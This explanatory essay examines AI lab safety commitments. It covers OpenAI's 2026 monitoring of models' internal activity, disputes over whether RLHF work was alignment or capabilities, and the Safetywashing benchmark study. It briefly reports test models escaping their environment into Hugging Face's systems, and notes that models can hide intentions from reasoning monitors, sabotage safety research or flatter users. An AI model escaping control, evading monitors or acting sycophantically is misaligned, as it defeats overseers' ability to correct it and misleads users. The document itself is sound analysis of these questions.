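In August 2026 OpenAI published another safety figure of 20%, which is easy to confuse with the earlier one. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model to produce output, rather than training it.

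OpenAI expanded its monitoring after models it was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token, a word or piece of a word. They pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. Staff who receive a serious alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity.

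The 20% is a share of the compute that OpenAI monitors, and the company has not said how much of its total that is, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out. Suppose a lab with 500 units of compute uses 50 of them to run monitored models. Monitoring then uses 10 units, or 2% of the lab's compute. If the lab instead uses 250 units to run monitored models, monitoring at the same 20% rate uses 50 units, or 10%. Even a cluster that ran only monitored models would use a sixth of its compute for monitoring, because every 100 units of work would need another 20. That is less than the fifth of a computing cluster reported in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

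Monitoring also has a different purpose from the work the superalignment team was supposed to do. It helps OpenAI catch bad behaviour in the models it is running now, and its cost rises and falls with their use. Alignment research is meant to find out how to build later models that behave well. OpenAI needs some of that research for the monitoring itself, since it has found that monitoring a model's reasoning can lead the model to hide its intentions. Altman distinguished between the two in remarks to the journalist Alex Heath that Mowshowitz quotes. He said OpenAI had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and also to monitoring, but gave no figure for either.

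The 2026 measures are in some ways better evidence of commitment than the 2023 pledge, because OpenAI had already started carrying them out when it announced them. It had paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. It was also moving safety and alignment work into its newly secured research environments before other work. A spokesperson said that OpenAI would not charge customers for the monitoring. But a lab with no interest in alignment research might still pay for monitoring to stop its models from breaking into other companies, so the measures are weak evidence of how OpenAI treats its researchers.

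### Other labs, and other measures

Outsiders have trouble estimating even the total compute of OpenAI's rivals, let alone the share used for safety research. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Anthropic probably had at least 1 million H100-equivalents and xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. Google owned roughly 5 million and Meta 2.3 million, but both also use their chips for work such as recommending videos and choosing advertisements, and Google rents many of its chips to customers. Epoch AI's best guess is that Google DeepMind used slightly under half of Google's total. It calls all these figures tentative and gives no safety share for any of the companies. If nobody outside Google knows DeepMind's compute to within several hundred thousand chips, any outside estimate of the percentage used for safety research would be guesswork.

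Published percentages would also be hard to compare across labs, because a small share of a large lab's compute can support as many experiments as a large share of a small lab's. A lab with 1 million H100-equivalents that gave 2% to alignment research would provide 20,000, as many as a fifth of OpenAI's estimated total at the end of 2023.

Counting people is easier, but people disagree about whom to count. Kahn put the superalignment team at about 25 when OpenAI dissolved it. That August, Fortune (2024) reported that about 16 remained of the roughly 30 OpenAI employees who had worked on the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI about as capable as a person). Kokotajlo said the departures weren't coordinated and described them as "people sort of individually giving up". If safety work goes on across the whole company, as OpenAI says, these counts miss a lot of people. When The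 New Yorker asked in 2026 to interview researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative replied "That's not, like, a thing", according to Tech Brew. The reply is embarrassing, but a press officer's confusion is poor evidence about staffing, and a few months later the company described alignment research on its most capable models.

The share of a lab's papers that are about safety may be the easiest number to collect, but it can be very misleading. Suppose a lab publishes 100 papers a year, 10 of them on safety. It then keeps its capabilities research secret and publishes only 20 papers a year, still 10 of them on safety. Its safety share rises from 10% to 50%, even though its researchers do no additional safety work.

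To check a pledge like OpenAI's, an outsider would need the amount of compute the safety team used, the type of chips, the team's requests and the company's responses, and a stable definition of safety work. OpenAI provided none of these in its 2023 announcement, its reply to the senators or its 2026 post on monitoring.

### How a budget shrinks without a cut

A safety team's compute budget can rise while its share of the lab's compute falls. Suppose the lab with 100 units gives its alignment team 20, and later gives it 25 after growing to 500. The research director can truthfully report a 25% increase, although the team's share has fallen from 20% to 5%. This may not affect a team that mostly does theory, but it will affect one that studies the lab's newest models, because larger models take more compute to run. If each experiment now needs four times as much compute, the team can run fewer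 than a third as many experiments with 25 units as it originally could with 20.

Old hardware has a similar effect. Twenty chips that each do a quarter of the work of a new one are worth five new chips, but a manager who counts chips can report that the team has twenty. Matching hardware to the work is reasonable. Friar writes that OpenAI trains frontier models on "premium hardware" when capability matters most, and uses cheaper machines for high-volume work. But someone has to decide which hardware alignment research gets, and a lab can give it low priority without cutting its budget.

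The budgeting process can also gradually weaken a promise, as in the example of the imaginary vice-president whose product launches always took priority. OpenAI reassessed compute every quarter, so a four-year pledge could be cut in any of about sixteen rounds of budgeting, besides any flex requests in between.

A safety team can lose staff in the same way. If people resign one at a time and managers don't replace them, a team of 30 can shrink to 16 without any dismissals. The smaller team then has a weaker claim to compute, and with less compute, its remaining members have less reason to stay. Kokotajlo's description of people giving up individually fits this pattern, but it also fits researchers who had simply lost faith in the company's leaders.

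The easiest way for a lab to claim it kept its promise is to change what counts toward it. Suppose a lab owes alignment research 20 units of compute and provides 5, while using another 15 to filter harmful requests and monitor its products. If it redefines the promise as one about safety in general, it has kept the promise without giving alignment research any more compute. OpenAI's company-wide reading of its 2023 pledge would allow this, and might even let the company count its 2026 monitoring, though there is no report that it has done so. According to Tech Brew, Altman told The New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". Almost any work on a commercial model could qualify as safety-adjacent.

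All of these changes can have innocent causes, and a manager who makes them may not think of them as cuts. A record of what the team asked for, what it got and who decided would help tell neglect from bad luck. Managers rarely have a reason to keep such a record unless the budget is ring-fenced, meaning they can't move the money, staff or compute elsewhere without a recorded decision.

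## When has capabilities work been presented as alignment research?

Alignment researchers did much to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that made chatbots usable, so a lab can count commercial work as alignment research without saying anything false. In *What just happened?*, Ngo argues that they did so at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and that the line between alignment and capabilities research lost most of its meaning as a result. People still disagree about whether to call RLHF alignment.

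### How RLHF works

A newly trained language model predicts how a piece of text from the internet would continue. Someone who asks it for a story about a bear may get a list of other story ideas, because such lists are common online. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired 40 contractors and retrained one such model, GPT-3, in three steps to do what its users asked.

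First, the contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, a method called supervised fine-tuning. This helps a good deal, but *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a related OpenAI project, points out that imitation alone is unlikely to take a model far beyond the people it copies.

Next, the contractors ranked different answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. People can often tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't have written either. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. Nakano and colleagues set the scale so that the gap between two scores fixes the probability that a person will prefer one answer to the other. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, then

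P(person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

If two answers have equal scores, contractors should choose each one 50% of the time. An answer that scores one point higher should be chosen 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to bring these predictions closer to the contractors' actual choices.

In the last step, the language model answers about 31,000 more prompts and the reward model scores the answers, with no person involved. A learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to score higher. The reward model only approximates human judgement, so training against it for too long can teach the language model to write answers that score well but that people would dislike. Nakano and colleagues guarded against this with a penalty that grew as the language model diverged from its imitation-trained version.

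The method serves both alignment and sales because both require a model that does what its user intends, and the ratings reward that. In OpenAI's case, even the prompts came mostly from customers, who were using early versions of the model to draft text, answer questions and brainstorm. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mainly the contractors and the researchers, rather than to human values in general.

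Alignment researchers also want to know why a model behaves well, which can't be determined from ratings alone. A model that shares its users' aims could get the same scores as one that has only learned what raters reward, much as Cotra's network could learn colour instead of shape. Most customers have no reason to care about the difference as long as the answers are good.

OpenAI called the retrained models InstructGPT. The largest had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), the same as the original GPT-3, and raters preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of a version with only 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3's. On tasks that required it to stick to a given text, InstructGPT invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). It also produced about a quarter less toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be respectful,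 but it did not improve significantly on tests of bias.

The result for the small model is probably the best illustration of the overlap. It shows alignment researchers that human feedback makes a model follow instructions, while making the model bigger does not. It also shows product managers that a model less than a hundredth of the size, and therefore much cheaper to run, could please customers more.

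### Ngo's history of four projects

Ngo's first example is OpenAI's scaling of its GPT models before InstructGPT. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, led the scaling from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and GPT-3 and justified it in significant part as a way to help alignment research. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Geoffrey Irving, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, recalled that the team struggled to get models to obey instructions and decided to make them stronger. Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2.

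Ngo had also accused Amodei of being unwilling to hold back a paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably models improve with size. He withdrew the accusation after commenters gave evidence that OpenAI had delayed publication, by about six months according to one of them. The correction matters because holding back a result that would speed up rivals is the kind of restraint Ngo wanted.

Ngo remembers John Schulman, a founding member of OpenAI's staff who worked on WebGPT, arguing that web access would make a model more honest. A commenter who was on OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team at the time remembers telling everyone involved that the argument was poor, which makes Ngo's memory more likely to be right.

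Nakano and colleagues make a more modest case in the published paper, where they introduce WebGPT as research on long-form question answering, a "rising challenge" in language processing. They gave GPT-3 a text-only browser in which it could search, follow links, scroll and quote passages. They collected about 6,000 examples of people doing the same and about 21,500 comparisons between answers. They used about 16,000 of the comparisons to train the reward model and the rest to evaluate it. People preferred WebGPT's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

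The project did have an alignment element. The model had to quote its sources so that raters could check its claims without researching the subject themselves. Helping people judge answers they couldn't have produced is a central problem in alignment. The acknowledgements also credit Christiano and Beth Barnes, another alignment researcher, with suggesting the project. But a company that only wanted a good search assistant would have wanted the citations too.

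Ngo calls WebGPT the direct predecessor of ChatGPT and understands that ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code. A researcher who was on the team around then described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". This is one unnamed person's description, though both systems answered questions and used human feedback.

Ouyang and colleagues explicitly presented InstructGPT as alignment work. They describe it as a joint project of the OpenAI Alignment team, and their abstract calls models that give untruthful, toxic or unhelpful answers "not aligned with their users". Ngo complains that very little in this work or the papers before it differs from what a far-sighted person who cared only about capabilities would have done. That seems fair to the engineering but less fair to the measurements, because such a person would have had less reason to report that the model had not become less biased, or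 that the training made it worse at some standard tests. Ouyang and colleagues call the drop in test performance an "alignment tax" and show how to reduce it.

**Sparrow.** Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where he and Jack Rae began work in 2020 on Gopher, the lab's first large language model. He then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. The paper's title presented this work as "improving alignment of dialogue agents". Ngo considers Sparrow important for the later development of Gemini, Google's main commercial model. He quotes DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who had expected RLHF to fail but concluded afterwards, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

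Hassabis's remark is good evidence that the work had commercial value, because he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the contribution of a technique he had doubted. It doesn't show what Irving intended. Ngo also recalls colleagues at DeepMind arguing that language models were a safer route to advanced AI than training agents by trial and error. He thinks people who feared trial-and-error training should have been reluctant to pioneer RLHF, which applies it to language models.

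**Anthropic's assistant.** Anthropic's first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), openly states its purpose in passages that Ngo quotes, which was to train a helpful, honest and harmless agent. It says that earlier alignment researchers had an excuse for working on theory or narrow problems, because they had no general and highly capable AI to study. It argues that now that large language models existed, it was "time to tackle alignment directly".

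Ngo objects that the researchers, rather than making an existing assistant safer, created one in order to have something to align. He finds it absurd to describe building the predecessor of Claude, Anthropic's commercial model, in that way. A few months later, Ouyang and colleagues more neutrally described the idea as using language assistants as a testbed for alignment research. A testbed can be a legitimate scientific instrument, but this one led to a commercial product. Ngo does credit Anthropic for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT, though Amodei has said in an interview that it could have. That decision is some evidence that the company meant what it wrote, since an earlier release could have won it a large part of the market.

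### Christiano's defence

Christiano (2023) gave the fullest defence of RLHF in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, though he did not claim that RLHF solves alignment. He wanted it to lead to more ambitious methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. These methods also need a model to learn from human judgements that are slow and expensive to collect. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought this impractical, so they had no interest in what might go wrong with the more advanced versions.

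Christiano therefore argued for solving the simple problem first. He thought researchers who had never built a system with human feedback could only guess how it would fail, and few people would listen to someone who dismissed RLHF over a speculative flaw before anyone had tried it. He also thought that a community that avoided everything useful to industry would gain no engineering experience and would struggle to put its own ideas into practice when they were needed.

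He estimated that the harm was small, and called the estimate a wild guess. He put himself among the hundred people who had most accelerated AI between 2017 and 2020, but outside the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period, and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

Ngo replies that the next step never really happened. He knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research on supervising systems more capable than people, and says neither went very far. He says Anthropic handed more and more of the checking to AI systems instead of finding ways for people to do it.

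Christiano had conceded part of this three years earlier. In a discussion under his post, he said most of the follow-up research had not worked well on models the size of GPT-3. He had expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results on much smaller models, and was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. He thought the best argument against the value of his RLHF work was that he could have waited for others to do it and spent the time on approaches that suited small models.

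Unexpected evidence in Christiano's favour came up under Ngo's post. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of alignment research who is much more pessimistic than Christiano, had praised one of the early RLHF papers when it appeared. He liked that the paper anticipated that the method would break down under too much optimisation against the reward model, and measured how much it could take. Ngo said this moved him a little towards thinking that RLHF had been "a reasonable bet at the time". So at least one of the papers contained a finding about how alignment methods fail, as well as a better summariser.

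### Would ChatGPT have come anyway?

Christiano's low estimate depends on how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT. His post appeared in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's launch, but the original text did not mention ChatGPT. Ngo takes this as a reason to distrust the analysis. Christiano discussed ChatGPT at length in the comments, but only after Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, challenged him.

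Habryka argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano answered that the underlying models had improved a lot since GPT-3, but that the public had not noticed until ChatGPT let them try the models in a free and convenient chat window. He thought people would have found out soon anyway, probably with GPT-4 at the latest, and that supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect to RLHF. He also expected that Schulman's team would have built RLHF, or something equally good, without him.

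Habryka did not find Schulman's example convincing as evidence that others would have built RLHF. Schulman cared about safety too, and Habryka thought Schulman might have dropped the work if someone had argued forcefully that it removed a commercial obstacle. Habryka wanted evidence from people outside this circle, but the only other lab he knew of with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. Ngo later made the same point about chatbots in general.

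The InstructGPT results bear directly on Christiano's claim about supervised training, but Ngo misreads them. He quotes the finding about the 1.3-billion-parameter model and adds in brackets that the larger model had been through supervised fine-tuning, but Ouyang and colleagues were comparing the small model with plain GPT-3. The relevant comparison is with the supervised version, which InstructGPT beat 73.4% of the time. RLHF therefore added a good deal to supervised training, though this result is much less dramatic than a model beating one more than a hundred times its size.

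Barnes also objected that the small model had been trained to please a particular group of contractors and was then judged by the same group. Ngo first answered that this did not change his point much, but when a commenter pressed him, he agreed that it could bring the hundredfold figure "a long way down". Ouyang and colleagues had partly tested for this by showing answers to contractors who had produced none of the training data. These contractors preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The experiment was preliminary, and they said that broader groups of users still needed study.

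In late 2022, OpenAI moved from text-davinci-002, which used supervised training, to text-davinci-003, which used RLHF. Christiano had seen side-by-side tests of the two that showed a real but modest improvement. One commenter who had tried text-davinci-002 in several small Turing tests found ChatGPT clearly better at conversation, but others pointed out that OpenAI might also have changed the training data.

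The other comparison was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney and became known in early 2023 for hostile and unhinged replies. Habryka believed that Microsoft had released it without RLHF, and concluded that a chatbot without RLHF was not commercially viable. If Microsoft did release it without RLHF, this would be strong evidence against Christiano, because average scores on ordinary tasks can miss the rare replies that embarrass a large company. But Habryka was relying on an outsider's guesses about how Sydney was trained, and Ngo later repeated the claim as fact.

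Christiano and Habryka were closer than they had sounded once they gave numbers, though neither estimate rests on a model that anyone could check. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have added $10 billion to a total of $200 billion to $500 billion of investment in AI, or 2% to 5%. He guessed that not releasing it would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks, because he thought the new money would go more directly towards advanced AI and that a race between Google and Microsoft could have large effects.

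Another commenter argued that Christiano's work did no good if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they would not have. The reply was that work can matter by getting the same thing done sooner or in a different way, and that most work in science and engineering matters only in this sense. That answers the objection, but anyone who defends the work this way must count the earlier arrival of commercial chatbots as well as the earlier arrival of alignment experiments.

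### Does early progress prevent later jumps?

As described earlier, Ngo objected to the overhang argument because people used it to defend speeding up almost everything. Some commenters under his post thought he had attacked the wrong version of the argument. They agreed that faster progress now brings dangerous AI sooner, but argued that AI would then pass through the most important stage more slowly, because less hardware would exist when it got there. If most useful safety research needs models that are nearly dangerous, researchers should want as much time as possible with them.

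For example, suppose that labs which push ahead reach nearly dangerous models after 72 months and dangerous ones after 96. If they hold back, they reach nearly dangerous models after 108 months, but with so many more chips available that dangerous ones follow only 8 months later. Pushing ahead therefore gives researchers 16 more months with nearly dangerous models, but 36 fewer months to prepare before those models exist. It is worthwhile only if a month with nearly dangerous models is worth more than 2.25 of the earlier months.

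Christiano expected the great majority of effective safety work to happen when people could study systems close to posing a risk, since only those would show realistic forms of deception. He also preferred that training a transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because a lab already spending heavily would have less room to increase its spending suddenly.

However, AI progress attracts investment. If investors build chip factories because of an impressive chatbot, the extra hardware arrives early too. In the example, the 24 months might shrink to 8, and researchers would have lost 36 months for nothing. One defender of the argument for using up the overhang admitted that this effect could undermine it and had not worked out the details. Another commenter thought AI self-improvement would probably be fastest when hardware was growing most steeply, which would be about the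 worst time to try to use up the overhang.

Ngo adds that many people in AI safety now expect AI systems to improve their own software very quickly on existing chips. If they are right, a shortage of hardware will not slow progress in the way the argument assumed. A defender replied that even then, self-improvement would be slower with fewer chips. This is correct but limited, and when Ngo asked for a written version of the argument that he could assess, the defender knew of nothing better than Christiano's posts and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Nobody seems to have worked out the argument in detail, although people made large decisions based on it.

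Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising very capable models, was the most senior lab employee to answer Ngo there. He called the overhang arguments bad or half-baked in retrospect, but still defended studying capable models for a reason that doesn't depend on them. If researchers tried debate without first trying RLHF and the model improved, they would not know whether the debate had helped or whether any training on human judgements would have done as well. Marks thinks researchers who skip simple methods almost always regret it.

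Marks also thinks progress on alignment will inevitably make AI products more valuable and speed up capabilities, because many of the products' most visible faults are alignment faults. Company announcements tend to leave this out. He said he would change his own work if someone showed that Christiano's approach had made things worse overall, but he wanted the benefits counted as carefully as the harms. Ngo answered that nobody can reliably compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. His main complaint is about motivated reasoning, and he would rather judge whether people reason in a way that money and status can easily distort.

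### Automated alignment research

The same dispute is now about automating alignment research. In 2023, OpenAI's superalignment team planned to build an AI system that could do this research, and Ngo writes that Anthropic has pushed hard in the same direction over the past year. He expects Jan Leike, who led the OpenAI team and now works at Anthropic, played a significant part.

An automated researcher needs to read papers, think of experiments, write training code and interpret the results, and these skills are almost exactly the same whether it is trying to make a model more honest or better at selling insurance. Ngo suspects that if labs had tried to automate alignment research a few years earlier, they might have produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and are much more capable as a result.

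Better research tools do not help alignment research more than capabilities research unless a lab decides to use them that way. Suppose a lab has 100 alignment researchers and 900 capabilities researchers, and a new AI agent doubles everyone's output. The lab now does as much alignment research as 200 people used to, and as much capabilities research as 1,800. The ratio is still one to nine, but new models arrive sooner, so alignment researchers have less time to study each one. If the lab reserved the agent for alignment work, the ratio would improve to two to nine.

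Marks described the case for automation as a chain in which each generation of AI helps people make the next one safe. Each generation must fail to take over, because it lacks the ability or the motive, and must be good at safety research without sabotaging it. On this view, better research skills are valuable even if they also speed up capabilities, because people may be unable to keep up without them. Marks pointed out that some of the required skills, such as investigating an incident and reporting on it accurately, are hard to train because no automatic score can separate good reports from bad ones.

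Ngo thinks the plan has no reliable warning signal because a lab can't measure how close a model is to taking over. The lab could believe every step was going well until one failed. The former member of OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team called the case for improving models' conceptual research "very tenuous" and wished people would stop. Both sides agree that the skills overlap heavily, but they disagree about whether anything else could produce enough alignment research in time. Neither has much evidence on that so far.

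### The Anthropic Fellows papers

The Anthropic Fellows programme, which the company presents as a safety programme, gives people several months of research under experienced mentors. In an online exchange, critics objected that some of the resulting papers did more for capabilities than for safety. One participant replied that it would not matter much if a sixth of the projects ended up mainly about something other than safety and another sixth served both purposes. The participant argued that research often changes direction and that the world invests about thirty times as much in capabilities as in safety.

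The same participant put the true share of safety research higher, at about 5.25 projects in six. Moving one project in six to the other category changes the safety share by 17 percentage points, so the figure depends heavily on who classifies the projects. A critic was more concerned about the fellows, arguing that someone who joined a safety programme and was then offered a capabilities project would face an awkward choice, and should know that this could happen before applying.

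The discussion became heated when a critic used the word "safetywashing". Another participant, who knew several of the researchers, considered the word a personal attack. This participant was confident that the researchers sincerely cared about safety and thought the two disputed papers probably did more good than harm. Others answered that nobody had accused the researchers of scheming, and compared them to statisticians at a tobacco company, most of whom probably found some way to see their work as honest. They said that with billions of dollars at stake, outsiders should be able to ask whether a company's interests had influenced its safety research without having to prove bad faith.

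The comparison is harsh on the people involved, some of whom entered the field because they feared what AI might do. But the critics were right that sincerity doesn't determine how a paper should be classified. According to the programme's defender, the paper that served both purposes was openly advertised as capabilities research, which might have calmed the argument if people had paid more attention to it. If the defender is right, the paper was labelled honestly, and the remaining complaint was about the programme's name.

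### What the label leaves out

Dual-use work, which advances both safety and capabilities, is honest when the people responsible for it state both effects to everyone who relies on their description. Marks did this when he told his critics that some of his unpublished research makes models more commercially valuable. Ouyang and colleagues came close because, although they used the word "alignment" throughout, they also reported whose preferences they had trained the product on, how much raters preferred it, and where it had failed to improve.

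Dual-use research is misrepresented as safety work when someone mentions only its safety benefit to people who would decide differently if they knew the rest. A recruiter might describe an RLHF team to a worried graduate as alignment research and leave out that its work mainly serves the sales department. A lab might count the team's whole budget as safety spending. WebGPT could be an example, since its paper presented it as question answering while people inside OpenAI heard it justified as alignment work. But Ngo doesn't report whether Schulman also told them about its commercial uses, and several of them were experienced enough to work these out themselves.

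Capabilities work presented as alignment research would go ahead unchanged if nobody cared about alignment, and researchers learn nothing about alignment from its results. The earlier example of the forty engineers whose director renamed their project without changing it fits this description. InstructGPT and WebGPT do not, because they measured truthfulness and made answers easier to check. Scaling GPT-3 comes closer, since researchers learn nothing about alignment from a larger model until they study it. Christiano thought the best argument that people like him had done harm was their part in training language models, not their work on RLHF. Even so, Amodei appears to have defended the scaling as a help to alignment research, which is a weaker claim than calling it alignment research. OpenAI could have made that claim true by giving researchers enough time and compute to study its models.

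## Can benchmark scores separate safety progress from capability progress?

AI developers test their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Some benchmarks are said to measure safety properties such as honesty or resistance to misuse, and a lab can cite its scores on them instead of justifying why its research counts as alignment. But a higher score on a safety benchmark may only mean that the model has become more capable. *Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked how often this happens and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks it examined are closely tied to general capability.

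### How the study measured capability

The study covered 26 chat models and 27 base models, which haven't had the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. The models ranged from half a billion to 180 billion parameters. Nearly all the analysis used models with public files, because some of the measurements were difficult to make on closed models such as GPT-4o. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about the main products of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

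Each model took twelve capability tests, on subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and common sense. Ren and colleagues rescaled the results so that every test had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the twelve results that varies most from one model to another. If *z*₁ to *z*₁₂ are a model's rescaled results and *w*₁ to *w*₁₂ are the weights, then

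capability score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

Models that do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others, so a single number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in scores among the chat models and 78.3% among the base models.

The last step was to rank the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and to compare the rankings with Spearman's correlation. This is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated.

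### An example with five models

Suppose five models take two safety tests. Rank 5 is the most capable or the safest.

| Model | Capability | First safety test | Second safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 2 |

If no models tie, Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6*S* / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of models and *S* is the sum of the squared differences between their ranks. On the first test, only D and E are out of place, by one rank each, so *S* is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. On the second test, the ranks differ by 2, 3, 2, 0 and 3, so *S* is 26 and the correlation is 1 − 156/120 = −0.3.

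Suppose that C and D are a lab's old and new models, and the lab advertises D's higher safety score. On the first test, we would expect D to score higher because it is more capable, so the score gives customers little reason to think the lab has done any safety work. More capable models don't generally score higher on the second test, so capability is a poor explanation for D's rise from last place to second. A new safety technique might explain it, but so might training on the test's own questions.

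Five models are too few to put much weight on the second result, which could easily be chance. Of the 120 possible ways to order five models, 41 give a correlation of −0.3 or lower, while only five give 0.9 or higher.

### Which scores rise with capability

Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the average correlation between the capability tests was about 0.68, and the correlation between the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, is about 0.82. The table gives the main results for chat models, with every score oriented so that higher means safer.

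| What the benchmark covers | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer (MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena) | 0.79, 0.62 |
| Knowledge of ethics (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Hard questions used to study the supervision of advanced AI (GPQA, QuALITY) | 0.78, 0.89 |
| Older tests with deliberately misleading text (ANLI, AdvGLUE, AdvGLUE++) | 0.82, 0.66, 0.46 |
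| Social bias (Discrim-Eval, CrowS-Pairs, ambiguous BBQ questions) | 0.33, 0.29, −0.37 |
| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards (three kinds) | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Avoiding harmful conduct in text games (MACHIAVELLI) | −0.50 |
| Not telling users what they want to hear (Sycophancy) | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks (WMDP, three subjects) | −0.81 to −0.88 |

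The first row matters to the dispute over RLHF because a lab can do better on tests of human preference just by training a larger model. The contrast between ETHICS and Sycophancy is more worrying, since more capable models did better on questions about what people consider right but were also more likely to repeat a user's opinion back. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may track capability while tests of behaviour may not, though they warn against assuming this without measuring it.

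A small change in the questions or the scoring can reverse the result. BBQ's ambiguous questions don't contain enough information to answer them, so a model that picks an answer may be relying on a stereotype. Its other questions do contain the answer, and scores on those correlated with capability at 0.77. The benchmark's creators included them only for comparison, but Ren and colleagues say that Google DeepMind has reported scores on them as a safety result.

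Calibration, meaning how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy, has a similar problem. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and assigns 90% confidence to every answer, while another is right 60% of the time and assigns 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, a common measure in which lower is better, averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome. The first model scores 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, and the second scores 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. A lab could therefore improve a model's Brier score by making it more accurate, and present the result as better calibration. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

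Ren and colleagues also suggest three reasons why capability results get called safety results: people tend to assume that whatever a safety team publishes is about safety, companies want to look responsible, and researchers want grants. These reasons are plausible, but the data are about models and can't show how common any of them is.

### What a correlation can't show

Scaling up models can solve real safety problems. If larger models repeat fewer myths about medicine, their users benefit, even if nobody at the lab was trying to make the models truthful. The lab misleads people only if it presents the improvement as the product of safety research. Ren and colleagues partly agree, since they advise researchers to work on the problems that scale won't fix. In the published conference version of their paper, they argue that safety research should prioritise measures that don't correlate highly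 with scale.

That advice is reasonable if the improvement comes in time and the same growth doesn't create worse problems. The WMDP results suggest that the growth may create them. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes the related point that people may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-2 could not help design a weapon.

A correlation across models is also weak evidence about what one method did. Suppose a lab makes two copies of a model, trains one of them to admit ignorance, and sees its TruthfulQA score rise from 60 to 75 while its capability score stays the same. The training worked, even though TruthfulQA scores rise with capability across models. Ren and colleagues accept that such comparisons can be valid, and say the Brier score may be a good way to compare techniques on a single model. But they worry that researchers won't keep to such comparisons.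 Early work on how models handle corrupted inputs used measures that controlled for capability, but later papers moved away from them.

The two scores might also rise together because something else raises both. A company that can afford larger models can probably afford more safety training, and labs may improve both from year to year without one causing the other. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) corrects for release dates in its study of capability benchmarks by removing the part of each model's results that its release date predicts and analysing the rest. The same correction would be useful for safety benchmarks.

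Ren and colleagues also say that a weak correlation with capability does not prove that a benchmark matters for safety. A test that scored models by coin toss would have a correlation of about zero. Strong negative correlations can mislead too. WMDP is a knowledge test that counts right answers as unsafe, so a very weak model could get an excellent score. It is still useful for checking whether a lab has removed dangerous knowledge from a model that remains good at everything else.

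Some of the researchers had a stake in the results. Several had helped build HarmBench, which supplied the jailbreak tests that came out well. But Dan Hendrycks, who contributed the idea for the study, had also led the work on ETHICS, which came out badly.

### What happened with newer models

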